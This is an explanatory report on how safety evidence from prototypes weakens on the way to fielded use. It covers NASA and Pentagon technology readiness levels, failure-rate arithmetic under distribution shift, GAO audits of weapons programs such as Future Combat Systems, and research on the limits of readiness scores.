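# How safety evidence weakens as an AI system moves from prototype to fielded use

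## Readiness levels, prototypes and safety evidence

Engineers usually test a prototype to learn whether an idea works before anyone depends on the finished product. A developer, buyer or regulator often then offers the same results as safety evidence, meaning support for a claim that the system will not cause unacceptable harm in use. The prototype may be a demonstrator, which is built to show that a technology can work and usually runs under conditions its developers choose. The fielded system is the version that its intended users run routinely, outside the developers' direct supervision. The two can differ a good deal, for an artificial intelligence (AI) system as for a missile, and American aerospace and defense agencies have spent about fifty years developing terms to describe how far a prototype is from a fielded system.

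The inference from one to the other is easy to write down. Call the tested system S′ and the setting of the test C′. Call the fielded system S and its setting C. The argument then runs:

1. S′ behaved acceptably in C′.
2. S′ resembles S, and C′ resembles C, in every respect that affects harm.
3. Therefore S will behave acceptably in C.

Test reports supply premise 1. The argument also depends on premise 2, which often goes unstated. Premise 2 can be reasonable. Someone who pulls one steel bolt until it breaks learns a good deal about the rest of the batch, because the bolts and their loads hardly differ. But premise 2 is a factual claim that needs its own evidence, and a successful test of S′ in C′ does not provide it.

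### Five kinds of change

Premise 2 can fail because the system has changed. Developers enlarge a prototype, connect it to other equipment, swap a component or update the software. NASA treats such changes strictly. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), the white paper that set out NASA's nine-level maturity scale in detail, considers a new engine for a launch vehicle that already flies. The engine starts over at the level its own record supports, even though the vehicle has the top score. *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, an explainer on NASA's website, is stricter and puts a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells back at level 1, while the original design stays at level 9.

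Even when a system stays the same, the mix of cases it meets in use can differ from the mix its developers built or tested it on, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. In *Data Readiness Levels*, Lawrence (2017) points out that a company's records may be fully ready for predicting which customers will leave, but a whole band lower on the paper's readiness scale for predicting which customers will respond to a special offer. Lawrence was writing about preparing data for analysis, but the same reasoning applies to test sets, because a sample of cases that represents one use fairly may misrepresent another.

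Safety evidence from a prototype also depends on who operated it, often engineers and picked volunteers who know its quirks. The Pentagon long had no standard measure of how ready a technology is for safe and effective human use. In August 2025 its research and engineering office announced one in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), to be used alongside the older scale for technical maturity. Chris DeLuca, the official responsible for specialty engineering there, called the earlier lack of such a measure "a critical gap".

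Scale matters in two ways. A full-size machine may not behave like a small one, which is a familiar problem in chemical engineering. For software, the number of uses matters more. If a dangerous event happens once in every 100,000 uses, there is about a 1% chance of it happening in a pilot of 1,000 uses, but it will happen about ten times in a million uses.

Finally, test evidence weakens over time as equipment ages, adversaries adapt, and conditions change from those in the tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that experts say a readiness rating remains valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology evolves. The guide gives 15 to 30 years as the usual service life of military equipment.

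### The nine levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score from 1 to 9 for how far someone has demonstrated a technology. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which had no formal definitions until 1989, according to NASA. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) quotes the 1989 paper, which traced the scale to differing views between researchers and mission planners about what counted as proof of readiness. Part of the scale's purpose was to give the two groups a common measure for discussing readiness.

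NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. The examples in this table come from Mankins's white paper.

| Level | What someone has shown | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | How the strength of a new fiber varies with temperature |
| 2 | A possible application | Thin-film devices that would use a new superconductor |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and laboratory experiment | Super-cooled hydrogen reaching the state that a propulsion concept needs |
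| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | An avionics algorithm on a bench, with simulated vehicle inputs |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | A new solar-cell material, built into an array, in a vacuum chamber with artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A model or prototype working in a relevant environment | A small working radiator aboard the space shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype working in the operational environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as forerunner of later small rovers |
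| 8 | The finished system passing its qualification tests | A new control algorithm, loaded and tested on the Hubble telescope in orbit |
| 9 | The finished system succeeding in real missions | A new AI tool at work in mission control |

The Pentagon adopted the scale after GAO published a report on weapons programs in 1999. GAO concluded that maturing a technology before building it into a product was perhaps the most important determinant of the product's success, and it recommended wider use of TRLs. The Pentagon endorsed them in 2001 and issued a deskbook in 2003, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Congress later wrote the idea into law. A major defense program may not pass Milestone B, the official start of an acquisition program, when large-scale spending begins, until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.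 This makes Milestone B a readiness gate, a decision point that a program may pass only at a stated level of maturity. Olechowski and colleagues give the Pentagon's expected levels as 4 at Milestone A, 6 at Milestone B and 7 at Milestone C, where production begins.

The scale has since spread to other agencies. The European Space Agency produced a handbook in 2008, according to a chronology from NASA (2023), and the US Federal Highway Administration published a guidebook in 2017. In *From NASA to EU*, Héder (2017) traces how the scale entered European Union innovation policy. By then funders were using the levels to decide who could apply for grants, which is quite different from their earlier use in settling disputes between scientists and mission planners.

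### From a relevant to an operational environment

The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for safety. Up to level 6, a technology has to work in a relevant environment, which GAO defines as a test environment that simulates "the most important and most stressing aspects" of real use. At level 7, a prototype has to work in the operational environment itself, such as in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space.

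The difference between a relevant environment and an operational one is larger than the wording suggests, because somebody has to decide which aspects of real use are important. Under GAO's method, assessors define the relevant environment for each technology from the features of real use that they judge to be a risk to it. A relevant environment therefore reproduces the hazards that people anticipated. If the engineers thought of vibration, heat and dust, the test chamber includes all three, but it leaves out any hazard they didn't think of, even though that hazard is present in the operational environment.

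How much this matters depends on how well people understand the causes of failure. Mankins's level 6 example is a radiator that works by throwing off droplets of liquid. Whether it works depends on the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature. No chamber on the ground reproduces all three, so Mankins requires a flight in space even at level 6. For a new solar-cell material at level 5, a vacuum chamber is enough. In both cases, engineers know from physics which conditions a test must reproduce. Those conditions are much harder to list for software that has to cope with whatever its users type, or with the routines of a particular hospital, and there is less reason to trust a test built from such a list.

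Level 7 is also expensive, and programs have often skipped it. Mankins acknowledges that NASA had not always carried out this step and would normally reserve it for technology that was both critical to the mission and relatively risky. The law on Milestone B requires only a demonstration in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, and the responsible official can waive this requirement on national security grounds. GAO recommends reaching level 7 before system development starts, except in cases such as space, where a test in the operational environment may be impractical.

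GAO reports that "relevant environment" and "operational environment" often mean different things to different organizations, and its appendix contains examples. The Energy Department's level 7 requires a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment, so a technology can reach that level without the real-world trial required for the Pentagon's level 7. NASA's 2013 definitions for hardware, as GAO reprints them, use "operational environment" in the heading for level 6 but "relevant environment" in the description beside it. Anyone who relies on a level 6 or 7 rating as evidence needs to know which organization's definition was used.

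### How an assessment works

A technology readiness assessment is the formal review that produces these scores. GAO drew up its five-step version with help from more than 180 experts.

The first step is to write a plan and pick a team. GAO suggests three to five specialists from outside the program, to guard against bias. The plan specifies in advance which definitions the team will use, what evidence it will accept and how it will handle disagreement.

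Next the team identifies the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its operational requirements and if it is new or the program is using it in a new way. The second condition matters because program staff tend to approve familiar equipment without much scrutiny. GAO's screening questions therefore include whether the technology will work in a different architecture or environment from the one its designers intended. A footnote explains that a technology that is mature in one environment may be less mature in another, which is premise 2 in acquisition terms. The team usually starts with the program's work breakdown structure, a chart that divides the product into its parts, so that it can consider each part and record why it left some out.

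In the third step the team scores each critical technology. It looks at what the developers tested, where they tested it and what happened, and it interviews the test officials. For level 6 the file must cover how the test environment differed from the operational one, who ran the tests, how the results compared with expectations and which problems remain. Software has its own evidence list, under which developers at level 6 should understand from analysis how the test and operational environments compare, but analysis of the users' environment need only have begun. The team can then assign a score, ask for more information, or conclude that the evidence will not support a score. If it has grouped several technologies, the group gets the lowest of their scores, not the average.

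The fourth step is the report. Managers check its facts and attach a written response, and anyone who dissents has to supply evidence too. In the fifth step, decision makers use the findings. If a technology falls short, they can switch to a backup, revise the cost and schedule estimates, or commission a maturation plan, which sets out the work and money needed to reach the target level. GAO calls it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and carry on in the hope that it will mature on schedule.

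Readiness gates require a program to document what it tested, where, and how the test differed from real use. This is good practice for an audit trail, and much of it would improve a safety argument. But the gates exist to protect budgets and schedules, because weapons programs that began with immature technology typically ran late and over budget.

### Technology transition and the valley of death

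Technology transition is the process by which a technology moves from the laboratory that proved it to an organization that buys it and supplies it to users. Many technologies never get that far. Promising work often runs out of money or sponsors in the gap between research and acquisition, which people in defense acquisition call the "valley of death". The gap's position on the readiness scale reflects a change in funding. According to GAO, a technology that has reached level 6 and entered product development no longer relies on science and technology funding. If no acquisition program has a budget for it by then, the work stops.

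A high readiness score does not ensure that a technology reaches the field. Defense Acquisition (2025), the Pentagon's trade magazine, reports that by the end of 2022 a Pentagon innovation office had concluded that a technology could score well on both technical and manufacturing readiness and still match no funded requirement, or prove impractical for the troops. The office worked on a broader framework with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) lists five areas to check: whether the technology has proved itself under mission conditions, whether industry can produce it at the right cost and scale, whether procurement partners have committed, whether a validated and funded requirement exists, and whether users are willing and able to adopt it.

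These five questions are about adoption, so a technology could satisfy all of them and still injure people at a rate its buyers would not have accepted had they known it. The valley also affects the evidence, because a team that needs a sponsor has a strong incentive to show its demonstrator at its best. The sponsor then inherits test results from a setting it did not choose.

### From a level to a failure rate

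A readiness level records where a demonstration took place and how closely the thing demonstrated resembled the final product. GAO describes the scale as "ordered according to the characteristics of the demonstration or testing environment", and adds that an assessment does not assign a risk level to a project. Two prototypes can both be at level 7 even if one fails once in ten uses and the other once in ten million. Critics also fault the scores for other reasons, such as subjectivity, but this limit would remain even if assessors agreed on every score.

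Assessors do consider reliability. GAO wants test results that show adequate performance, with enough repetitions for statistical significance, and a program's requirements may include a reliability target. But a readiness level of 7 does not convey that information, and showing that a system works takes far fewer repetitions than showing that it seldom fails. A prototype with a true failure rate of 9.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding thirty times in a row. Thirty straight successes are impressive in a demonstration, but they provide almost no evidence about how reliable a machine will be when thousands of people use it every day.

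A readiness scale can include reliability. *Definition of each Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*, from the Malaysian oil company Petronas, reserves the top level for equipment that has run in the field for more than three years "with acceptable reliability". Mankins's level 9, by contrast, covers the last round of bug fixing after launch, for which the white paper suggests about 30 days.

What a safety claim needs is an expected failure rate in the intended use. Divide the inputs a system may meet into types. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs that belong to type *i*, and *f*ᵢ the rate at which the system fails on that type. Then

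expected failure rate = Σ *p*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the types. Suppose that there are only two, ordinary and unusual, and that the system fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 10% of unusual ones. Unusual inputs make up 1% of the test set and 5% of real use.

| Type of input | Failure rate on that type | Share of test set | Adds to test failure rate | Share of real use | Adds to real failure rate |
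|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 99% | 0.099% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Unusual | 10% | 1% | 0.100% | 5% | 0.500% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.199% | 100% | 0.595% |

The failure rate has tripled, although the system has not changed and handles each kind of input as well as before. Over a million uses, a developer who relied on the test would expect 1,990 failures but get 5,950.

Harm can grow faster than the failure rate. Multiplying each term by *h*ᵢ, the average harm from a failure on type *i*, gives the expected harm per use. If a failure on an unusual input does twenty times as much damage as one on an ordinary input, the shift in the table raises this figure almost fivefold. The same formula covers the other kinds of change. Modifying the system changes the values of *f*ᵢ. New users change the mix of inputs and also affect *h*ᵢ, since an experienced operator may catch an error that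 a novice would act on. Total expected harm is the sum multiplied by the number of uses, and any of these quantities can drift over time.

A developer who knows the failure rate for each type of input can correct for a new mix by weighting each rate by that type's new share. But this takes more data than most tests provide. A test set of 1,000 inputs with the proportions above contains only ten unusual ones, and there is a 35% chance that the system will get all ten right. The developer would then record a failure rate of zero for the inputs that cause most of the failures in use. The correction also can't account for a type of input that never came up in testing, because there is no failure rate to weight.

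## Weapons programs that began with immature technology

A readiness gate works only if someone is willing to hold a program back. American weapons programs offer the longest public record of whether this happens, because GAO has audited them for decades and began scoring their technologies on the readiness scale in the late 1990s. Some programs passed a gate with immature technology, and others took a route that had no such gate. GAO mostly measured cost and delay, and very little of what it reported concerns accidents, so the record is better evidence of how large organizations handle readiness ratings than of how often immature weapons hurt people.

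### The brilliant antiarmor submunition

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), which led the Pentagon to adopt readiness levels, covered 23 technologies, 19 from five weapons programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology to determine its readiness level when it entered a product's design. Programs that launched with key technologies at levels 6 to 8 had met their cost, schedule and performance targets or were on course to meet them. Programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns and delays, partly because of those technologies.

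The brilliant antiarmor submunition had the least mature technology of all. The Army wanted a weapon that could attack armored vehicles up to 500 kilometers away, finding them by their noise. A contractor proposed it in 1985, Army leaders accepted it, and it went straight to a program manager with little or no review by the Army's own scientists. At that point the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, which put it at level 2. The infrared seeker, warhead, navigation unit and data processors were at level 3. Engineers still had to reduce the noise reaching the sensor, give its microphones enough range and shrink it to fit, all on a schedule written for delivering a product. The Army did not build a prototype of the sensor until more than six years after the program's launch. By the end of 1998, development costs had grown by 88% and the schedule had slipped by 62%. Program officials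 attributed at least part of this to unknowns about the new technologies.

It is hard to tell from this study how much of the cost growth and delay was due to immature technology. GAO picked the companies for their success and some of the weapons programs for their problems, and the managers assigned the readiness levels after they knew how things had turned out. Ambitious programs may also run late for reasons unrelated to readiness. The Comanche helicopter's development costs doubled, but GAO acknowledges that changes to the program's scope, funding and pace contributed.

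A comparison within the Comanche program is more convincing, because all its technologies went through the same budget changes. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and had relatively few problems. The integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision system started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5.

The military could wait for technology to mature before starting a program. The Marine Corps badly wanted a faster amphibious vehicle, but delayed the program's launch from 1991 to 1995 after Navy researchers advised that the engine technology was not ready. In 1999 the program was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates, although GAO thought it too early to report a final result.

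### Future Combat Systems

The Pentagon agreed with GAO in 1999 that a technology should reach technology readiness level 7 before it went into a weapons program. Four years later, the Army began the largest acquisition program it had ever planned, though none of the program's critical technologies had reached that level.

Future Combat Systems was a plan to equip an entire brigade from scratch and connect everything in it through a wireless network, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an after-action study for the Army. By 2008 the plan had shrunk from 18 systems to 14, including eight types of crewed vehicle to replace tanks, infantry carriers and howitzers, along with drones, ground robots, sensors and a missile. GAO's *The Army's Future Combat Systems' Features, Risks, and Alternatives* (2004) explains that the new weapons were to weigh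 a fraction of what existing ones did but be as lethal and as hard to destroy. The network was meant to make up for the thinner armor by letting crews see the enemy first and shoot first.

Development of the Army's Future Combat System started in May 2003, and by August the Army had extended it by two years, according to Nextgov's *Future Combat pushed to next decade* (2003). GAO's *2009 Is a Critical Juncture for the Army's Future Combat System* (2008) collects the Army's own readiness ratings, which show why a delay was likely.

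| Critical technologies at | Start, May 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Level 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 |
| Level 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 46 | 44 |

GAO's best-known finding about the program is that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature almost five years after the start. That count comes from the last column and uses level 7 as the standard for maturity. The Pentagon preferred level 7 but accepted level 6, which 32 of the 44 had reached. But technologies were supposed to reach at least level 6 by the beginning of development, when only 10 of 52 had done so. The Army had expected all of them to reach level 6 by 2006, but by 2008 it expected this to happen no earlier than 2009.

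The individual ratings were less solid than they appear in the table. GAO found that the Army had lowered seven of them since the program began. The Army had rated the active protection system, which was supposed to stop incoming rockets and missiles before they hit a vehicle, at level 6 based on one design, but then chose another that was at level 5. It also rated a new family of radios at level 6, although the office developing them said that three of their component technologies were not mature enough for that score. No independent reviewer had examined the latest ratings. In 2009 the Army still could not get its level 6 rating for the vehicle-mounted radio validated, according to Defense One's *Data packets* (2009).

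Even the two technologies at level 7 were scored on evidence from other vehicles and another gun. The first was medical monitoring equipment that the Army was already supplying to brigades with Stryker vehicles, and the second was a guided artillery shell that existing howitzers could fire. The Future Combat Systems vehicles that would carry the medical equipment did not exist yet, and Army reports had identified a risk that the shell would not be fully compatible with the new cannon. The evidence was real, but applying it to the new systems depended on premise 2, which nobody could test until the new vehicles existed.

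Army engineers stopped tracking a technology once it reached technology readiness level 6 because they considered the remaining work systems integration. GAO disagreed because integration often involves adapting a technology to the space, weight and power available in its intended setting, which is much of what level 7 requires.

The disagreement mattered for the safety of the crews. Three layers were to protect them: the network would help them avoid being shot at, active protection would stop most of what the enemy did fire, and light armor would deal with the rest. GAO asked what would happen if each layer fell 10% short. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer was meant to stop 90% of the threats that reached it, independently of the others. One threat in a thousand would then get through all three. If each layer stopped only 81%, about seven in a thousand would get through. The result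 could be worse if a single cause, such as jamming, weakened two layers at once. Separate readiness scores for the radio, the interceptor and the armor do not show this combined effect.

For the system as a whole, the Army relied on simulations. Its user representative expected the new brigades to do at least as well as existing forces, but said nobody would know their true capability until the Army had tested real equipment. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, warned in 2007 that simulations of this kind almost certainly miss important aspects of live behavior. Most of the crewed prototypes were not due until 2011, and most tests of the complete network would come after the 2013 decision to start production. By the time of that decision, Congress would have appropriated about $39 billion. The software estimate had tripled, from 32 million lines of code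 to 95 million, although the Army attributed the latest increase to counting operating systems it had previously left out.

Army leaders disputed GAO's next report on Future Combat Systems (DefenceTalk, *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS*, 2009). The Pentagon cancelled the program later that year, though parts of it survived as separate programs. GAO had projected that development spending would reach $18 billion by then.

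Immature technology was only part of the problem. RAND found that most of the program's requirements had received no technical analysis before Milestone B, and that planners had expected mainly high-intensity wars between states and underestimated how much intelligence needs would differ in other kinds of conflict. A higher readiness level would not have corrected that misjudgment, because a sensor could pass every test in an exercise built around tank battles and still be of little use for finding insurgents in a town.

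### The middle tier pathway

The Pentagon now puts many of its most expensive new programs on a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition". According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest programs on this route. The route has two branches, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and a program on either branch is supposed to finish within five years. By law, a middle tier program does not count as a major defense program, however much it costs, so it does not need the Milestone B certification unless it later moves to the standard route.

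Pentagon policy reserves the pathway for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years and excludes programs that mainly develop technology. But the policy sets no minimum readiness level, and it allows programs to use the pathway to speed up "capability maturation" before they transfer to another one. That wording leaves room for a program manager to use the pathway for promising but unproven technology.

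GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, which it defines as technology readiness level 6 or lower, or level 5 or lower for satellites. Some technologies were at level 3 or 4. GAO also looked at eight of the programs now on the pathway and found that seven still had immature technology, though that proportion may not hold for all middle tier programs.

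The true share may be higher than 18 in 40. Since 2018, 11 programs have started on the pathway without identifying any critical technologies, the step that triggers a readiness assessment. The Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle joined the pathway in 2018 but identified its critical technologies only seven years later, and several turned out to be immature.

Nine programs that entered the pathway with several immature technologies have made limited progress in maturing them. The Air Force moved its program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber from the pathway to the standard route, and now expects a first usable capability 14 years after the program began. GAO contrasts such cases with the F-15EX fighter, which entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. This comparison makes GAO's argument look slightly stronger than it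 is, because the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that the Air Force has flown since the 1970s and would probably have been quick on any pathway.

Programs ended up using the middle tier to mature technology largely because, according to GAO, they lack another mechanism for bringing a technology to the point where a program can quickly adopt it. This gap is another example of the valley of death, and the pathway offered programs a budget beyond it.

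The middle tier is an expensive place to learn from immature technology, and military users are waiting for the product. One could still defend using it this way, since research laboratories expect failed tests and a prototype that goes no further may have taught the Pentagon something worth knowing. But the middle tier also blurs the line between a demonstrator and a fielded system, because a successful prototype may itself go to the troops. Test results that would have been adequate for deciding on further development then have to support a decision about use.

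### Why programs start early

Money is the most concrete reason weapons programs began with immature technology. GAO reported in 1999 that the Pentagon's science and technology organizations spread about $8 billion a year over several thousand projects, while far fewer weapons programs shared about $30 billion. A laboratory that needed $100 million to bring one technology to a high readiness level would have had to cut deeply into its other work, but a major weapons program could cover that amount.

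The Air Force began the Airborne Laser in 1992 as an eight-year research project to bring the laser and its beam control to about level 6 or 7 before any weapons program started. The project needed $800 million in total and close to $200 million in some years, a large part of the service's science budget. In 1996, with the two technologies still at levels 3 and 4, the Air Force turned it into a weapons program. The project's former manager told GAO that users would otherwise have regarded it as a scientific curiosity. The change brought in the money, but the new program had to pay for more expensive demonstrations aimed at everything the users wanted, and these did not necessarily do more to prove the basic technology.

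Once a program has a budget, a manager who asks for another year to fix a technology may lose the funds planned for the next phase, and perhaps the whole program. Rejecting a technology can be just as hard. The Pentagon told GAO in 1999 that program managers could already do this, but GAO's cases suggested otherwise. The Comanche's manager asked for looser requirements because he doubted that the avionics and night vision would be ready in time, but the officials responsible for the requirements thought him too averse to risk and turned him down. At Ford, the Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system at technology readiness level 8 because it cost too much. Ford could lose customers to other carmakers, whereas the military usually waits for a late weapon and pays the higher price.

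Optimism also contributes. For some of the Comanche's technologies, the Army was satisfied if a research project existed and was due to finish in time. Its forecasts for Future Combat Systems were too optimistic more than once. It first expected every technology to be at level 6 by 2006, then forecast that 80% would be there in 2007, when the actual figure was 73%. Honest misjudgment could explain such errors, and so could the rewards for making a program look good. GAO's *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) blames incentives in the acquisition process for encouraging officials to start programs too soon, exaggerate performance and understate cost and risk. The people who benefit from an optimistic estimate are also seldom still in their jobs to answer for it. By the Pentagon's averages in the 1990s, a typical program went through four managers, eight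 acquisition executives and seven secretaries of defense.

Sometimes officials know that a program is not ready and start it anyway. Army officials acknowledged to GAO that Future Combat Systems was not really ready for development when it won approval, but they believed that starting was necessary to create "irreversible momentum". On this account, the Army went through the readiness gate early to remove the option of stopping, which the gate is supposed to preserve.

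### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's argument for moving faster starts from the harm caused by delay. Its major programs now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, and in that time adversaries adopt new technology and the weapon's own parts go out of date. The F-22 fighter was on course to have almost 600 obsolete components by 2000, while it was still in development. A weapon that arrives too late also leaves troops exposed to whatever it was meant to counter, and a readiness score doesn't measure that exposure. In its 1999 reply to GAO, the Pentagon said that the urgency of the threat also had to be considered in decisions about new weapons, and GAO agreed.

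The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy, issued in November 2025, prioritizes speed but still includes checks on readiness. GAO reports that under the strategy, technology maturation plans and lists of critical technologies would help officials oversee middle tier programs, and readiness assessments would inform every program's risk management. For rapid prototyping, however, an assessment could cover only integration, which is sensible if the components are already mature but may miss the main problem if they aren't. In January 2026 the Pentagon also acknowledged that its system for developing new technology had limitations and told its chief technology officer to modernize the organizations involved.

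GAO shares the goal of speed but thinks immature technology slows programs down. In July 2026, it recommended that programs intended for rapid delivery start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. This would still allow risky research, but it would stop a program from promising a delivery date that depends on unfinished research.

The Pentagon agreed with the new recommendation, as it had with GAO's recommendations on Future Combat Systems in 2008. It had also generally agreed in 1999, when GAO asked it to require something close to level 7 before committing to a weapon. GAO lists the new recommendation as open, which means it has not yet confirmed any action.

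## What readiness scores measure and how well they predict

GAO advises starting programs only with mature technology, on the assumption that readiness scores help predict how programs turn out. Engineers who use the scale have described many problems with the scores, and several researchers have compared the scores with records of cost and delay. Programs with mature technology seem to have shorter delays, but the evidence on cost is conflicting. In some of these studies, measures of the whole design predict results better than scores for its parts.

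### Problems that users report

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people about readiness levels at seven organizations that develop hardware: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They sorted the interviewees' complaints into 15 challenges. Seven concern system complexity, six concern planning and review, and two concern the validity of the scores. BP supplied seven of the 19 interviewees, including an independent consultant, so a large share of the evidence comes from the oil industry.

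A common complaint was that the scale rates each component separately, although the components have to work together. An engineer at Alstom considered a technology unready until it integrated with what surrounded it, but the company had not found a way to include this in its scoring. A technology manager at BP traced many of the industry's big mistakes to poor management of interfaces, the points where components connect. The consultant said two pieces of equipment often don't match, or need several rounds of changes before they work together.

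Reusing a proven component in a new setting causes a similar problem. Under a flowchart in NASA's handbook, a unit keeps level 9 only if its configuration and environment are both identical to those in which it has already operated. If the configuration changes, the unit drops to level 5, even in the same environment. This is a strict reading of premise 2. The handbook implies that one immature replacement part lowers the rating of a whole vehicle, but people at NASA told the interviewers that the agency was still considering whether it does.

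The scores also depend on who assigns them. The person who knows a complex technology best is often the one leading its development, who may be optimistic about it or competing for money. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favors a technology inevitably gives it a higher level than everyone else. At Bombardier, reviewers read the same definition but disagreed about what it required: one asked for a specific test, while another was satisfied with a simulation.

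*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) asked engineers and managers, reached mainly through an international society for systems engineers, which of the 15 challenges matter most. It received 167 usable responses, and 113 people completed the ranking exercise. Each person saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so one person's score for it could range from −5 to 5.

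| Challenge | Times picked as most critical | Times picked as least critical | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration of components | 237 | 30 | 1.83 |
| Maturity of interfaces | 193 | 27 | 1.47 |
| New component or environment | 188 | 41 | 1.30 |
| Maturity of the whole system | 135 | 35 | 0.88 |
| Imprecise definitions | 116 | 76 | 0.35 |
| Subjective scoring | 123 | 106 | 0.15 |
| Waivers for technologies that miss a gate | 60 | 151 | −0.81 |
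| Visual display of the scores | 32 | 334 | −2.67 |

The top four all concern things that a single component's score leaves out. Respondents disagreed about the importance of subjective scoring, which was low on average. They picked it as most critical 123 times, more often than imprecise definitions, and as least critical almost as often. Differences between workplaces may explain the disagreement, since bias matters less where independent reviewers assign the scores.

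Integration may have ranked first because about three-quarters of the respondents belonged to the systems engineering society, and systems engineers spend much of their time on integration. But the interviewees had raised the same problem independently. A 2020 journal article by Olechowski, Eppinger, Joglekar and Tomaschek, which combines interviews with a survey, also concludes that users find the challenges of system complexity most critical.

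Many defense programs may have no readiness score. Legg (2025), in *An Exploration of Methodologies Used to Measure Technology Maturity*, looked at programs too small for a mandatory readiness assessment, generally those worth less than about $3 billion. Of 61 people who completed a questionnaire, 14 were eligible and willing to be interviewed, and Legg interviewed eight, all from the Pentagon's acquisition university. Between them they named eight methods of assessing maturity but described only one being used in a smaller program. They attributed this to cost, time and lack of knowledge. Legg could not check their accounts against program records, and eight interviews can't establish how common assessments are. The interviews do suggest that research on large programs may not describe ordinary practice in smaller ones.

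### Why averaging the levels is unsound

A large project may have hundreds of readiness scores. BP gave the managers of one project a bar chart covering more than 500 components. Managers with so many scores want a single number for the whole system, and some researchers have produced one by averaging the scores.

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of its categories but not the distances between them. Level 6 is higher than level 5, and level 5 is higher than level 4, but nothing in the definitions makes the two steps equal, so averaging levels isn't meaningful. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) point out in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* that the letters A to I would serve just as well as the numbers 1 to 9.

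The choice of numbers can change which system looks more mature. The risk analyst Edmund Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels, and fitted a curve to their answers:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × (level)³

Suppose that system A has two components at level 6, while system B has one at level 3 and one at level 8.

| System | Component levels | Average level | Average adjusted level |
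|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |
| B | 3 and 8 | 5.5 | 3.58 |

System A ranks above system B on the original numbers but below it on Conrow's adjusted ones, although both sets put the nine levels in the same order. The adjustment doesn't settle which system is more mature, because it depends on what the experts meant by "maturity". El-Khoury and Kenley ask what it would mean to call level 9 two and a half times as mature as level 6. They suggest asking instead about something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

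Some models weight the average by component cost, which adds another problem. A cheap seal can matter more to a system than an expensive housing, but an immature seal would barely lower a cost-weighted average.

Taking the lowest score avoids the arithmetic problem, because the lowest-ranked component stays the same whatever numbers stand for the levels. GAO's method does this for groups of technologies. But the lowest score doesn't show how much work remains. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, a device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. The valves were at level 3, so the whole device was rated level 3, which alarmed management. A test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5 quickly and with little effort, while another component at level 3 might need years of research.

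### How mature parts can make an immature system

Even the lowest component score can overstate a system's readiness. Two components may each have worked in real use, but never together. One may draw more power than the other can supply, or send data in a format the other can't read. Neither component's record would show this, because the fault is in how they connect.

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten components make 45 pairs. If every pair connects, and each connection has an independent 99% chance of working, there is a 36% chance that at least one will fail. Real systems have fewer connections, but some failures involve three or more components at once, and checking every pair would not find them.

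Brian Sauser and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an integration readiness level, which scores each connection from 1 to 9. They combined these scores with the component scores into a system readiness level between 0 and 1. Engineers at John Deere tried the method on a project and gave up when the matrix multiplication didn't work. A NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody wanted a score for the whole system, but "nobody has come up with anything that's useful yet". El-Khoury and Kenley also criticize the calculation for doing arithmetic on ordinal scores, though their recommendations still list it as an alternative to averaging.

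Assembling parts and testing the result is a more direct way to learn whether they work together, and levels 6 and 7 require roughly that. The scale therefore takes integration into account, but assessors often apply it to one component at a time. A component can be rated level 7 on one vehicle and keep that rating in the plans for another, as the medical equipment in Future Combat Systems did.

### Do the scores predict cost and delay?

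The best evidence for the scores comes from comparing programs that started with mature technology to programs that started with immature technology. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 Pentagon programs. Those whose technologies were at level 7 or higher at the start of development finished practically on time and on budget. For the rest, development costs grew by an average of 32%, and the average delay was 20 months.

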